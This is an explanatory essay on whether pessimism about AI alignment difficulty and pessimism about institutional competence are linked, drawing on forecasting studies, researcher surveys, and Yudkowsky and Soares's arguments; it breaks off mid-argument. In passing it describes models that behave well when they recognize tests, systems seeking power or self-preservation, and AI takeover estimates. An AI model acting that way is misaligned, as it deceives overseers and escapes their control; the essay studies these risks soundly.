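# Why pessimism about AI alignment and pessimism about institutions go together

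## What are the two beliefs, and are they independent?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this will be, and about how well governments and AI companies will handle the danger. People who expect alignment to be hard also tend to expect institutions to handle it badly, and people who expect it to be fairly easy tend to think better of institutions, even though the two questions seem separate, one being about machine learning and the other about politics and business. Whether people are justified in holding the two beliefs together depends on why the beliefs go together.

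### How hard is alignment?

How hard alignment looks depends partly on what the word means. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it means that AI systems do what people want and keep doing so as they become more capable, which is close to the definition above. Much current research uses a narrower definition. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists mostly don't know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice they study behaviour and aim at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." An even narrower definition appears in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), where a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so aligning it just means making it better at tasks. Someone who uses the word that way will naturally report that alignment is going well, without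 contradicting a colleague who worries about systems cleverer than their overseers. The colleague's worry is the one relevant to the belief that alignment is hard.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to P versus NP, the best-known open question in theoretical computer science. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, uses this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He expects success if the job is only to train away bad behaviour that developers can easily detect, which he thinks is no harder than building the steam engine. But he still thinks Apollo-level difficulty is very possible, even though he considered most models at the time pretty well aligned.

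Hubinger's reasons mostly concern whether people can check what a model does. A person who can read through a model's actions and see what went wrong can correct the model and try again. This stops working once a system does things too complicated for its overseers to follow. A model might also behave well in tests because it recognizes them as tests. Hubinger worries most about training by trial and reward on long tasks such as running a business, where money and influence help with almost any goal. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance that misalignment from this kind of training would be a catastrophic problem, and in late 2025 he still thought developers had barely begun such training.

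What does it mean, though, to call alignment "as hard as the steam engine"? In the discussion under *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a blog post written in reply to Hubinger, one reader pointed out that the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that the safety problems resemble those of steam engines, or that solving them takes about as much total effort. The reader preferred total effort, and suggested that one could crudely relabel Olah's axis in person-hours. This is the useful reading. Technical difficulty is how much research, time and care alignment would take, whoever does the work, and the number of hours a problem needs doesn't depend on whether anybody puts them in. (The ten-level scale in *How difficult is AI Alignment?* goes by the kind of technique that would suffice, from systems that come out aligned by default to a problem that is impossible in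 theory. It too leaves open whether anyone would apply the technique.)

### What is institutional competence?

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates how hard the problem is from how well people handle it. He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave partly covered in toxic slime, which gives off poison gas when touched and represents loss of control over AI. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts slime safely (safety research), a weak flashlight to find it with (the ability to judge risk), and the option of standing still until they have cleared the way (restraint in building more capable systems). They can't choose how much slime there is or how hard it is to remove, which Carlsmith calls the "problem profile", but they can choose how to deal with it.

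Pessimism about alignment and pessimism about institutions overlap because good safety research is part of how well a civilization responds. A person who says "we'll never solve alignment" may mean that the problem is enormous or that too few people are working on it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, distinguishes these explanations. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he says he believes humanity can solve technical problems this difficult when it tries, but he doesn't think the field is trying.

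Institutional competence, then, is how well governments and AI companies notice, understand and act on a danger. It has at least four parts:

- The default response is what governments and companies will do about AI risk without special effort from today's safety advocates.
- Coordination capacity is the ability of rival companies or states to agree on costly restraint, such as a halt, and keep to it.
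- Company diligence is how carefully an AI company tests its models, applies known safety methods and holds back unsafe ones.
- Response to warning shots is what institutions do after an event short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough that it could change what people do.

A person can rate these parts very differently. For example, an official who has spent two years watching AI companies test their models might think they do it well. She might expect legislators to ignore the subject until something goes badly wrong, then pass strict laws within months. She might also see almost no chance that the United States and China would agree to a halt and keep to it. She would then rate company diligence and response to warning shots high, and the default response and coordination capacity low. Her answer to a survey question about whether institutions are "competent" on AI would depend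 on which part came to mind.

Another way of separating technology from institutions comes from economics. Aligning a system may take extra money or time, or reduce its performance, and researchers call this the alignment tax. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other extreme, alignment removes everything that made the system useful. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax: researchers can reduce it, or companies and governments can be willing to accept it. Reducing the tax is a technical matter, while the willingness to accept it is an institutional one.

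### Can every combination be true?

If alignment is either hard or easy, and institutions are either competent or not, there are four possible worlds. (Both are really matters of degree, but two levels of each are enough for the logic.)

| | Institutions are competent | Institutions are incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is hard** | The work takes many years. Rival developers agree to hold back until someone has finished it. | The work takes many years. Nobody waits. |
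| **Alignment is easy** | A few months of known methods suffice. Every leading company applies them. | A few months of known methods suffice. The leading company skips them to stay ahead. |

None of these contains a contradiction. The top right cell is the outlook of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at least as summarized in *The Alignment Problem*, a 2022 forum post by a much more optimistic writer. The post gives separate arguments for his two claims. The first is that humanity can't coordinate to stop, because it failed to do so with nuclear weapons, which are physical, expensive and comparatively easy to monitor. The second is that alignment is hard, because a method that contains a weaker system may fail against one much smarter than its designers. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

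In the bottom right cell, alignment is easy but institutions fail anyway. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes how this could happen. The leading developer knows how to align a superintelligent system, but doing so takes time, and the company rushes ahead without it for fear of a competitor. Institutions can also fail after alignment has succeeded, for example when a system does exactly what a censor intends. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even successfully aligned systems don't necessarily make society safe.

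The left-hand column needs less defence. Alignment could be hard while institutions are willing to wait for a solution, or easy while companies do the work it requires. People do hold the mixed views, though they may be fewer.

Two claims are logically independent when every combination of true and false is possible. Two such claims allow four combinations, and *Logical Dependence and Independence in the Tractatus* gives the general rule that *n* independent claims allow 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2015) gives the example of "Paula is Canadian" and "Quincy is Australian," where neither claim determines whether the other is true.

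The two beliefs do meet in forecasts of catastrophe, and it is easy to mistake this for a connection between the beliefs themselves. Carlsmith describes the overall chance of failure as a sum over possible levels of difficulty *d*:

P(failure) = Σ P(*d*) × P(failure | *d*)

The first term describes how hard the problem is, and the second describes how civilization would cope with a problem that hard. Suppose hard and easy are equally likely, and institutions would fail on a hard problem 80% of the time and on an easy one 20% of the time. The total chance of failure is then 50%. Better institutions might cut those failure rates to 50% and 10%, which would lower the total to 30% without any change in the technical problem.

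Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has published estimates with roughly this structure. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. His view of the technical problem is presumably the same in both cases, so the more than tenfold difference comes from political will and the time it allows. When someone says only that the risk is high, it is therefore hard to tell whether the reason is pessimism about alignment or pessimism about institutions.

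### Independent in what sense?

Logical independence rules out very little about what a sensible person should believe, and it is compatible with a strong correlation in what people do believe. An example that doesn't involve AI helps to distinguish between how two beliefs are logically related, what people should believe, and what they do believe.

Suppose a town is getting a new bridge. The bridge may be hard to build because the riverbed may be deep mud, and the builder may be careless. Either claim could be true without the other, or both could be true or false, so they are logically independent.

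One resident, Ana, assigns a probability of 50% to mud and 40% to a careless builder. These probabilities are her credences. Then a survey finds mud. If her credence in carelessness stays at 40%, the two claims are independent for her. But if she believes that careful firms avoid muddy sites, the survey should make her more suspicious, and her credence might rise to 60% (had the survey found rock, it would have dropped to 20%). Dependence within a person means that learning one claim is true would change the person's credence in the other. If Ana instead thought that the council hires its best builders for its worst sites, finding mud would lower her credence in carelessness.

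Two beliefs can be correlated across people even if each person treats them as independent. Suppose half the town gives 80% to mud and 80% to carelessness, and the other half gives 20% to each. The correlation across the town is perfect, yet every resident could treat the claims as independent, so that hearing about the riverbed would not change anyone's opinion of the builder. Each pessimist would then give 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% to mud and carelessness together, and each optimist would give 4%. The town's average credence would be 50% for each claim and 34% for both, which is higher than the 25% that independence would seem to require. Anyone who saw only these averages would wrongly think that the residents connect mud with carelessness.

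The reverse can happen too. If every resident had exactly Ana's credences, the two beliefs would not be correlated across residents, because the residents would not differ. Each resident would still revise one belief on learning that the other was true.

Political scientists have used a similar distinction for decades. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used "static constraint" for cases where knowing one of a person's attitudes helps predict the others, and "dynamic constraint" for cases where a change in one attitude would require the person to change another. He thought that logic explained little of either. American adults who wanted more government welfare services, for instance, also tended to insist on lower taxes. Some beliefs go together because they suit people in a particular social position, while others spread in "packages", and people can learn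 which beliefs go together without learning why.

In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2020), Alexander Coppock and Donald Green tested whether static constraint brings dynamic constraint. They gave people either no opinion piece or one of four from newspapers, on railway funding, a flat tax, veterans' healthcare or Wall Street. All four made a libertarian case, with much the same complaints about government waste and interference in markets. They then asked everyone about all four subjects. One sample consisted of 2,181 "elites", such as congressional staff, journalists and people in finance, whose answers on different subjects had an average correlation of 0.22. An opinion piece moved this group's views on its own subject by about 0.22 standard deviations, and their views on the other subjects by about 0.01.

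This evidence has limits. In the elite sample, the spillover could still be as large as about a quarter of the direct effect. More importantly, an article about railways gives readers little reason to change their minds about veterans' hospitals, so the lack of spillover may be reasonable. People who have argued about AI for years might also connect their beliefs more tightly than readers of a single article do. Still, the experiment shows that two beliefs can be correlated across people, even well-informed people, with hardly any sign that changing one belief changes the other in the same person.

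Ordinary surveys can't show which of these is present. Brandt and Morgan (2022) point out in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems* that a survey taken at one moment mixes variation within people with variation between them, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Researchers have to follow the same people over time, run an experiment, or ask people directly whether learning that alignment was easy would make them think better of the companies. Even then, the answer shows only how someone's beliefs are connected, not whether they should be. Ana, for example, might be wrong about which firms bid for muddy sites.

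### Why might the two beliefs go together?

One possible explanation for the correlation is that people who think alignment is harder hold institutions to a higher standard. Suppose two people both predict that AI companies will do six months of testing before each major release. The one who thinks alignment is easy calls this responsible, while the one who thinks it needs ten years of research calls it hopeless. They disagree about whether the companies are competent, even though they predict the same behavior. If this explains most of the correlation, then the correlation reflects what people mean by "competent" more than any disagreement about how institutions will behave.

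The two kinds of pessimism could also go together because of shared causes or shared evidence. If AI advances very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, researchers have less time to solve alignment and governments have less time to notice that they need to act. Someone who expects this has a reason to be pessimistic about both, while someone who expects slow progress has a reason to be optimistic about both. Holding the two beliefs together would then be reasonable, provided that the expectation about speed is well founded and does bear on both.

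The remaining explanation is temperament or politics. Some people may be gloomy about most things. Others may distrust large companies or governments on principle, or may have picked up both beliefs from the people they talk to. The correlation would then be like the one in the divided town, where learning about the riverbed gave nobody a reason to think worse of the builder.

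## How strong is the evidence that they go together?

The evidence that the two kinds of pessimism go together is thin. Three studies come close to the subject, but none compared the same people's views on how hard alignment is and how well institutions will cope. People who follow the debate about AI often take the correlation for granted, and at least one forum post asserted it in 2021.

### Two groups who disagreed about the risk

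In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Nine of the eleven "sceptical" participants were superforecasters, people with very good records at predicting world events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

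The sceptics and the concerned participants barely converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since each side could summarize the other's arguments much as the other side would have.

Most of the written argument concerned four questions: whether AI would advance far enough by 2100, how common dangerous goals would be in advanced systems, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and whether society's responses would be adequate. The argument about dangerous goals comes closest to being about technical difficulty, and the argument about responses is about institutions. The concerned group was more pessimistic on both. When asked for the concerned side's best arguments, a participant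 with the alias Yael wrote that "alignment looks really hard, civilizational coordination also looks hard." Dean, a sceptic, expected research to improve alignment and expected testing, security and restrictions to keep early systems safe.

This is the best evidence that the two beliefs go together, but institutions may have mattered less to the pessimists than to the optimists. In a survey at the end, no concerned participant named policy responses as their main disagreement with the other side, while some sceptics named society's response. One of them, Blake, thought people have a much stronger instinct for collective self-preservation than the concerned group believed.

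A low estimate of risk didn't always reflect confidence in the technology. In a recorded conversation, Blake said current safeguards didn't look sufficient and was unsure whether people would invent better ones in time. Blake still put the risk at around one in a thousand, largely because the world seemed too complicated for any particular story of doom to come true.

### Do their forecasts fit the pattern?

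The written arguments fit the correlation fairly well, but the numerical forecasts fit it badly. Participants estimated the probability of dozens of events, a few of which concern alignment research or government action. The table gives each group's median.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, someone finds a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it carefully accept | 5% | 5% |
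| By 2030, the US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| By 2030, the US is carrying out at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% |
| By the end of 2030, the US government has carried out at least 5 of the same 12 policies | 36% | 50% |
| By 2030, the US and China both belong to a well-informed international body that checks compliance with AI standards | 25% | 15% |
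| By 2030, enforced international agreements halt AI development for at least six months | 5% | 3% |
| By 2100, someone builds powerful AI but it is not widely deployed | 4% | 20% |

The groups gave similar answers in the first row, but this probably doesn't show that they agreed about technical difficulty. The question has an early deadline and concerns a theoretical solution, which the sceptics didn't think mattered much. Finding one would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2% and left the median sceptic's unchanged. Someone could easily give a theoretical breakthrough a 5% chance whether they expect ordinary engineering to keep AI safe or think that only a breakthrough would work.

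On most of the policy questions, the people worried about AI expected more government action than the sceptics did, which at face value is the reverse of the correlation between the two kinds of pessimism. The exception is the question about five policies, where the concerned group gave 36% and the sceptics 50%. Participants spent about an hour on that question and about ten minutes on each of the other policy questions, so it may be the best guide to what they thought.

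It also shows how unstable such numbers are. Anyone who puts the chance of at least five policies at 50% should put the chance of at least four at 50% or higher, but the median sceptic put it at 15%. Not everyone answered every quick question, and the wording differed slightly, but it is hard to trust a measurement that reverses when people think for longer.

Even stable forecasts of this kind wouldn't show how competent each group thought institutions were, because the two groups expected different futures. The concerned group gave a 17% chance that by 2030 an AI system would kill more than 10,000 people or do more than $10 billion of damage within three days, and the sceptics gave 3%. Governments are more likely to regulate after a disaster, so someone who expects more disasters should expect more regulation without thinking any better of governments. Forecasts about companies have the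 same problem. The concerned group gave a 30% chance that developers would try to shut down an expensive system of their own after it had sought power, and the sceptics gave 5%. The concerned group probably gave the higher figure because they expected more systems to seek power, though they could also have trusted developers more.

What the groups predicted also differed from what they thought adequate. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that testing would become compulsory, and put the risk of catastrophe at 21% whether or not it did. Someone with these views can expect government to do a good deal and still think it falls far short, which is consistent with the pessimists applying a higher standard.

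The last row of the table fits the correlation better. Sceptics gave about a 20% chance to a future in which someone builds powerful AI but people don't deploy it widely, five times the concerned group's figure. The reasons the question allowed for included a coordinated decision to hold back, which would take considerable competence, but also AI being too expensive to use. The answers don't show which reason participants had in mind.

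### What happened when people changed their minds?

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates of the chance of catastrophe during the project, and none raised them. Three of the six cited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now looked more likely. Another, who had hardly considered regulation at first, went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about it and concluding that at least the EU and the US were somewhat likely to adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk.

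These three people came to think more highly of institutions and, as expected, became less worried overall. In the explanations Rosenberg and colleagues quote, none of them mentions having come to think that alignment is easier. If the two beliefs were tightly linked within each person, good news about governments might have made them more optimistic about alignment too. Three short explanations can't establish that it didn't, since nobody asked them whether their view of alignment had changed.

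The episode also casts doubt on an obvious way to test whether a person's views depend on each other, which is to ask people how they would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three of them changed their estimates after policymakers started paying attention.

Rosenberg and colleagues published their data, so someone could check whether the individuals who gave low odds to a solution to alignment also gave low odds to regulation. But they leave the relationships among their forecasting questions to future work, and 22 people are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The participants also came from two communities with different reading, friends and habits of argument. Any two views on which the communities differ will look correlated, so for this purpose the study is closer to a single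 comparison between two groups than to 22 separate observations.

### What did researchers answer in surveys?

Bensinger (2021) avoids comparing two opposed camps by surveying people who work on AI risk. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, he sent two questions to about 117 people at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and received 44 replies. The first question asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

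Across the 19 pairs of answers that Bensinger prints beside respondents' comments, the correlation between the two questions is about 0.7. This would be strong evidence that the two kinds of pessimism go together if the first question measured only pessimism about institutions and the second only pessimism about alignment. The questions don't separate the two beliefs that way, even though the first concerns work that people fail to do.

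A high answer to the first question could mean that the problem is enormous or that people will do too little about it, so the answers don't separate these two views. The remark that "we'll never solve alignment" is ambiguous in the same way. To make the comparison concrete, Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand well-coordinated researchers who work on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced AI arrives. But one respondent pointed out that a civilization that did this would already be willing to give up a great deal of speed and competitiveness. The imagined world therefore has better institutions as well as more research.

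The second question also combines technical and institutional risks in one number. One respondent gave it a slightly higher answer than the first because, even after researchers solve the technical problems, the people building AI "might not follow what the technical research says to do," which would be a failure of company diligence. Another respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, gave two institutional reasons for the gap and one technical reason: a developer might apply a solution badly or not at all, competition might disadvantage anyone who spent resources on alignment, or alignment might be impossible.

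Respondents also differed on which question covered the same failure. One used the first question to cover failures caused by people not knowing about safety research, not caring about it, or misapplying it. Another excluded work on deployment from the first question, and so answered 20% to the first and 50% to the second. A third, who answered 98% and 96%, expected the people deploying AI not to care what happened. This respondent still counted the result as unintended, because those deployers would have expected, in the back of their minds, something better than instant death. Without that reading, the second answer would have fallen to about 85%.

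A strong correlation between the two answers mostly shows that people who are worried about AI give high numbers to questions about AI going wrong. The 19 printed pairs also over-represent the most worried respondents, who left more comments. Bensinger cautioned, too, that people who thought the subject important may have been more likely to reply.

A more recent survey reached well beyond the safety field. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and believed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." People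 in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

None of the nine statements is about how well governments or companies will behave. The one about turning AI off comes closest, since someone has to decide to do it, but Field classed it as a technical belief and respondents probably read it that way. Field also asked how soon people *should* build AI as capable as the best human scientists, but that is a question about policy preferences, and people who want a slower pace may or may not expect companies to slow down.

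The survey is still useful because it shows that beliefs about AI cluster even among working researchers. Hardly any of the safety researchers agreed that we can always turn AI off. They averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.9 for academics, though there were only about ten safety researchers and most came from a single fellowship programme. It is less clear whether opinions about institutions belong to the same clusters, because the few hints in the free-text answers are mixed. One respondent, asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, expressed distrust of companies but little fear of misalignment, writing that the pressing danger is not AI destroying humanity but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways."

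### How can the choice of people create a correlation?

The way researchers find participants can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population, or hide one that does. A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose that 400 people calculate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying two probabilities: that alignment is hard, and that institutions will fail to cope. (This treats an easy problem as harmless, which it may not be.) Half the people give 40% to alignment being hard and half give 4%. Half give 40% to institutional failure and half give 4%. Suppose also that the two beliefs are completely uncorrelated, so that 100 people hold each combination. Their estimates of the total risk are then:

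| | Institutions fail: 40% | Institutions fail: 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is hard: 40%** | 16% | 1.6% |
| **Alignment is hard: 4%** | 1.6% | 0.16% |

Now suppose someone recruits one group whose total risk is above 10% and another whose total risk is below 1%. Only the people at 16% and 0.16% qualify. The first group is pessimistic about both alignment and institutions, and the second is optimistic about both. The correlation goes from zero to perfect because the recruiter left out the 200 people with mixed views.

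Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. This was sensible, since they wanted to study a disagreement. But selecting people this way means the concerned group would probably have been more pessimistic about both goals and responses even if the two beliefs were unrelated in the general population.

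Selection of this kind exaggerates existing differences but can't create them where everyone agrees. The chance that someone develops powerful AI by 2100 also feeds into the total risk, but both groups thought this very likely (the medians were 88% and 90%). Real estimates also depend on more than two factors. A person could qualify as a sceptic only because they think it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, even if they have a low opinion of both alignment research and governments. The real correlation between the groups' views would therefore be less than perfect, but selection would still raise it.

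Public debate can exaggerate the correlation in the same way the recruiter's groups do. Someone whose estimate is 1.6% has less reason to write a book about the end of the world, or a rebuttal to one, than someone at either extreme. If the best-known people in the debate mostly have very high or very low estimates, the correlation will look stronger among them than it is in general.

Recruiting from inside the field of AI safety has the opposite effect. Suppose people join the field if they are worried about alignment, institutions, or both, and otherwise find other work. In the example, the 100 people at 0.16% stay away, leaving 300. Half of those who think alignment is hard are pessimistic about institutions, but everyone who thinks it is easy is, because otherwise they wouldn't have joined. The correlation is therefore −0.5 inside the field, although it is zero in the population. Statisticians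 call this Berkson's paradox, and it occurs whenever either of two qualities is enough to get someone into a sample.

Bensinger's respondents all worked on long-term AI risk, so this could affect any survey like his, including one with better questions. A positive correlation inside the field would be stronger evidence, since it would have appeared despite a bias in the other direction. A zero or negative correlation would be weak evidence about people outside the field. The size of the effect depends on how worried a person has to be before joining. If only people with estimates above 10% joined, everyone in the example's field would hold both pessimistic beliefs, leaving no variation to correlate.

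### What would a direct measurement look like?

Asking about each part of a risk estimate separately is better than asking only for the total. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI divides the path to catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. Comparing people's answers premise by premise would come closer to measuring the two beliefs, but that assumption makes the answers harder to interpret. Someone estimating whether people could contain a misaligned system must assume that developers have already deployed it and that it has already done serious harm. They are then judging institutions that have failed once, and might have a low opinion of those even if they have a high opinion of institutions in general.

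Estimates built up from premises can also differ from direct ones by a lot. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration answered a series of questions taken from Carlsmith and arrived at about a hundredth of their direct estimate. The sceptic said they had deliberately set the direct estimate on the high side because 2100 is a long way off and a forecast of 0% seemed wrong.

A proper test would choose researchers without regard to how worried they are, preferably from inside and outside the safety field. It would ask them how many years of research they think alignment needs, and separately what they expect institutions to do in a scenario that is the same for everyone. For instance, if a leading company's newest system failed a safety test while a rival was three months behind, how long would the company delay its release? This question separates the forecast from any judgement about whether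 the delay would be long enough. The test would also need many more people. With 22 randomly chosen participants, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.7. With 200, the range would narrow to roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

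## Why do some expect institutions to fail?

The most developed argument for pessimism about institutions comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. His thesis of civilizational inadequacy holds that societies often fail at important tasks they could manage, because the people able to act have bad incentives or bad information. His colleague Nate Soares later added the example of the response to COVID-19, which he saw as a practice run for AI.

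### How can a society fail at something it could do?

Yudkowsky set out the thesis in *Inadequate Equilibria*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2017), announced as a book on "civilizational dysfunction and outperformance." (Outperformance is what an outsider can sometimes achieve where the experts are stuck.) Yudkowsky sorts the causes of dysfunction into three mechanisms:

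- The people who make a decision may gain little from making it well, or may even lose by it.
- Someone may have the information a decision-maker needs but no credible way to pass it on.
- An arrangement may be stable because nobody can do better by leaving it alone, even though everyone would be better off if they all left together. Economists call any arrangement that nobody gains by leaving alone a Nash equilibrium.

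The book's main example is about infants who can't absorb enough food through their intestines, so hospitals feed them through a vein. For years the standard American mixture took its fat from soybean oil, and long use damaged many infants' livers, sometimes fatally. European doctors could use Omegaven, a fish-oil product that seemed to harm the liver much less. American hospitals needed special permission to use it because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't approved it.

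All three mechanisms help explain why this lasted so long. People blame a regulator for approving a harmful product, but hardly anyone blames her for children who die while a good one awaits approval. Parents would have chosen the hospital with the healthiest infants, but they couldn't easily compare hospitals, and a hospital that boasted of its results would have sounded like any other advertiser. A doctor who switched alone risked trouble with insurers and lawyers, but would have risked little if every doctor had switched at once.

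The FDA did approve Omegaven in June 2018, according to Harvard Medical School's *Intravenous Lipid Emulsions*, about seven months after the book came out. Infants died during the long delay, and a delay could be even worse with AI if nobody gets a second chance. But the example doesn't show that institutions never correct themselves.

*Inadequate Equilibria* also can't show how often institutions fail, since it focuses on failures and leaves out the many drugs that regulators approved in good time. Another of its examples may be wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's central bank had cost the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money, and that the economy picked up once the bank changed course. Barnett (2023) objected in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* that Japan's growth figures don't show this turnaround. The mechanisms the book describes are familiar to economists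 and surely operate in many places, but it gives no rate of failure that anyone could apply to AI.

### Do the mechanisms apply to AI?

Bad incentives explain some of the danger from AI, but they explain more of what happened to the infants. A company's owners keep much of the profit from releasing a powerful system first, while the whole world bears the risk. Unlike the drug regulator, an AI executive would die with everyone else in the worst case. An executive who races ahead anyway must also think that the danger is small, or that a rival would run the same risk regardless.

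The problem of credible information fits AI better. A company knows what its tests found, and outsiders mostly don't. If it announces something alarming, people may suspect it of advertising how powerful its product is, or of wanting rules that burden smaller rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related problem in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Washington they often met policymakers who thought the companies had AI under control, while people in the industry told them that regulation would fix the problem. They also cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but thought humanity would be more likely to rally as the risk grew. These are anecdotes from two campaigners, but each side could plausibly come to rely on the other when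 neither can check what the other is doing.

Yudkowsky considers the third mechanism the most important in general, and it is also the one that most worries people about AI. Every leading AI company might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that pauses alone for a year loses customers and staff to rivals that carry on, and makes the world hardly any safer.

### Would people act on a clear sign of danger?

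An optimist might reply that people will overcome these problems once the danger is obvious. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that it will never be obvious in the way that matters. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do more or less anything a human mind can.)

The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. In the groups of students, each person tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, so they all saw calm people.

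Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is near, but none that will work like a fire alarm. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. People still leave when they hear an alarm, because they know that everyone else has heard it too and nobody will think them foolish. He expects every sign of AGI to be open to dispute, so anyone who acts on one will feel that they are acting too early.

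He supports this with cases in which experts misjudged their own fields. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he was flying two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he oversaw one. At one conference, most of a panel of AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave hesitant answers.

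He also cites a survey in which researchers gave even odds of full automation within 44 years when asked about "every task", but within 121 years when asked about "all occupations". This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, the researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for several specific jobs, which may have pushed their last answer later.

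Even a clear sign of danger from AI might not get institutions to act, because of what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. In his example, a country that uses a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank accounts won't fix the system after thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country competent enough to fix it could have avoided building it.

Taken literally, the law is too strong, as a later example from Yudkowsky and Soares helps to show. In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed its three astronauts. NASA worked out the probable causes, and six of its next seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?*, another of the online resources, explains that NASA was already close to doing the job properly, so a shock was enough to put it right. But this is much easier to say in hindsight. Before the fire, NASA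 had filled a cabin containing flammable materials with pure oxygen, and an observer could reasonably have called that a massive and obvious failure.

The prediction about embarrassment hasn't held up well either. Yudkowsky expected people to feel nervous about calling AGI imminent until almost the end. By 2025, according to the same online resources, AI companies were saying openly that they were working on superintelligence, but a policy adviser whom Yudkowsky and Soares knew thought that most of Congress didn't believe them. This lack of credibility is the second mechanism again. Another commenter on the essay noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and something similar might work for AI if governments decided beforehand how to respond to particular signs.

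### What did the response to COVID show?

In early 2021 Soares was telling effective altruists, members of a movement that funds much work on AI risk, to do all they could to make government sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. He was especially concerned with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, often to learn how it might evolve. Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, judged that they had achieved "approximately nothing." His argument goes roughly like this:

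1. COVID killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it was a very loud warning about dangerous pathogens.
2. Restricting dangerous pathogen research should be far easier than restricting AI. Few researchers want to do such work and governments often pay for it, whereas there are enormous commercial interests behind AI and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.
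3. Governments didn't restrict the research, or do anything comparably useful.
4. Institutions that fail at an easier task after a loud warning will probably fail at a harder one.
5. So a warning shot from AI probably wouldn't produce sound AI policy.

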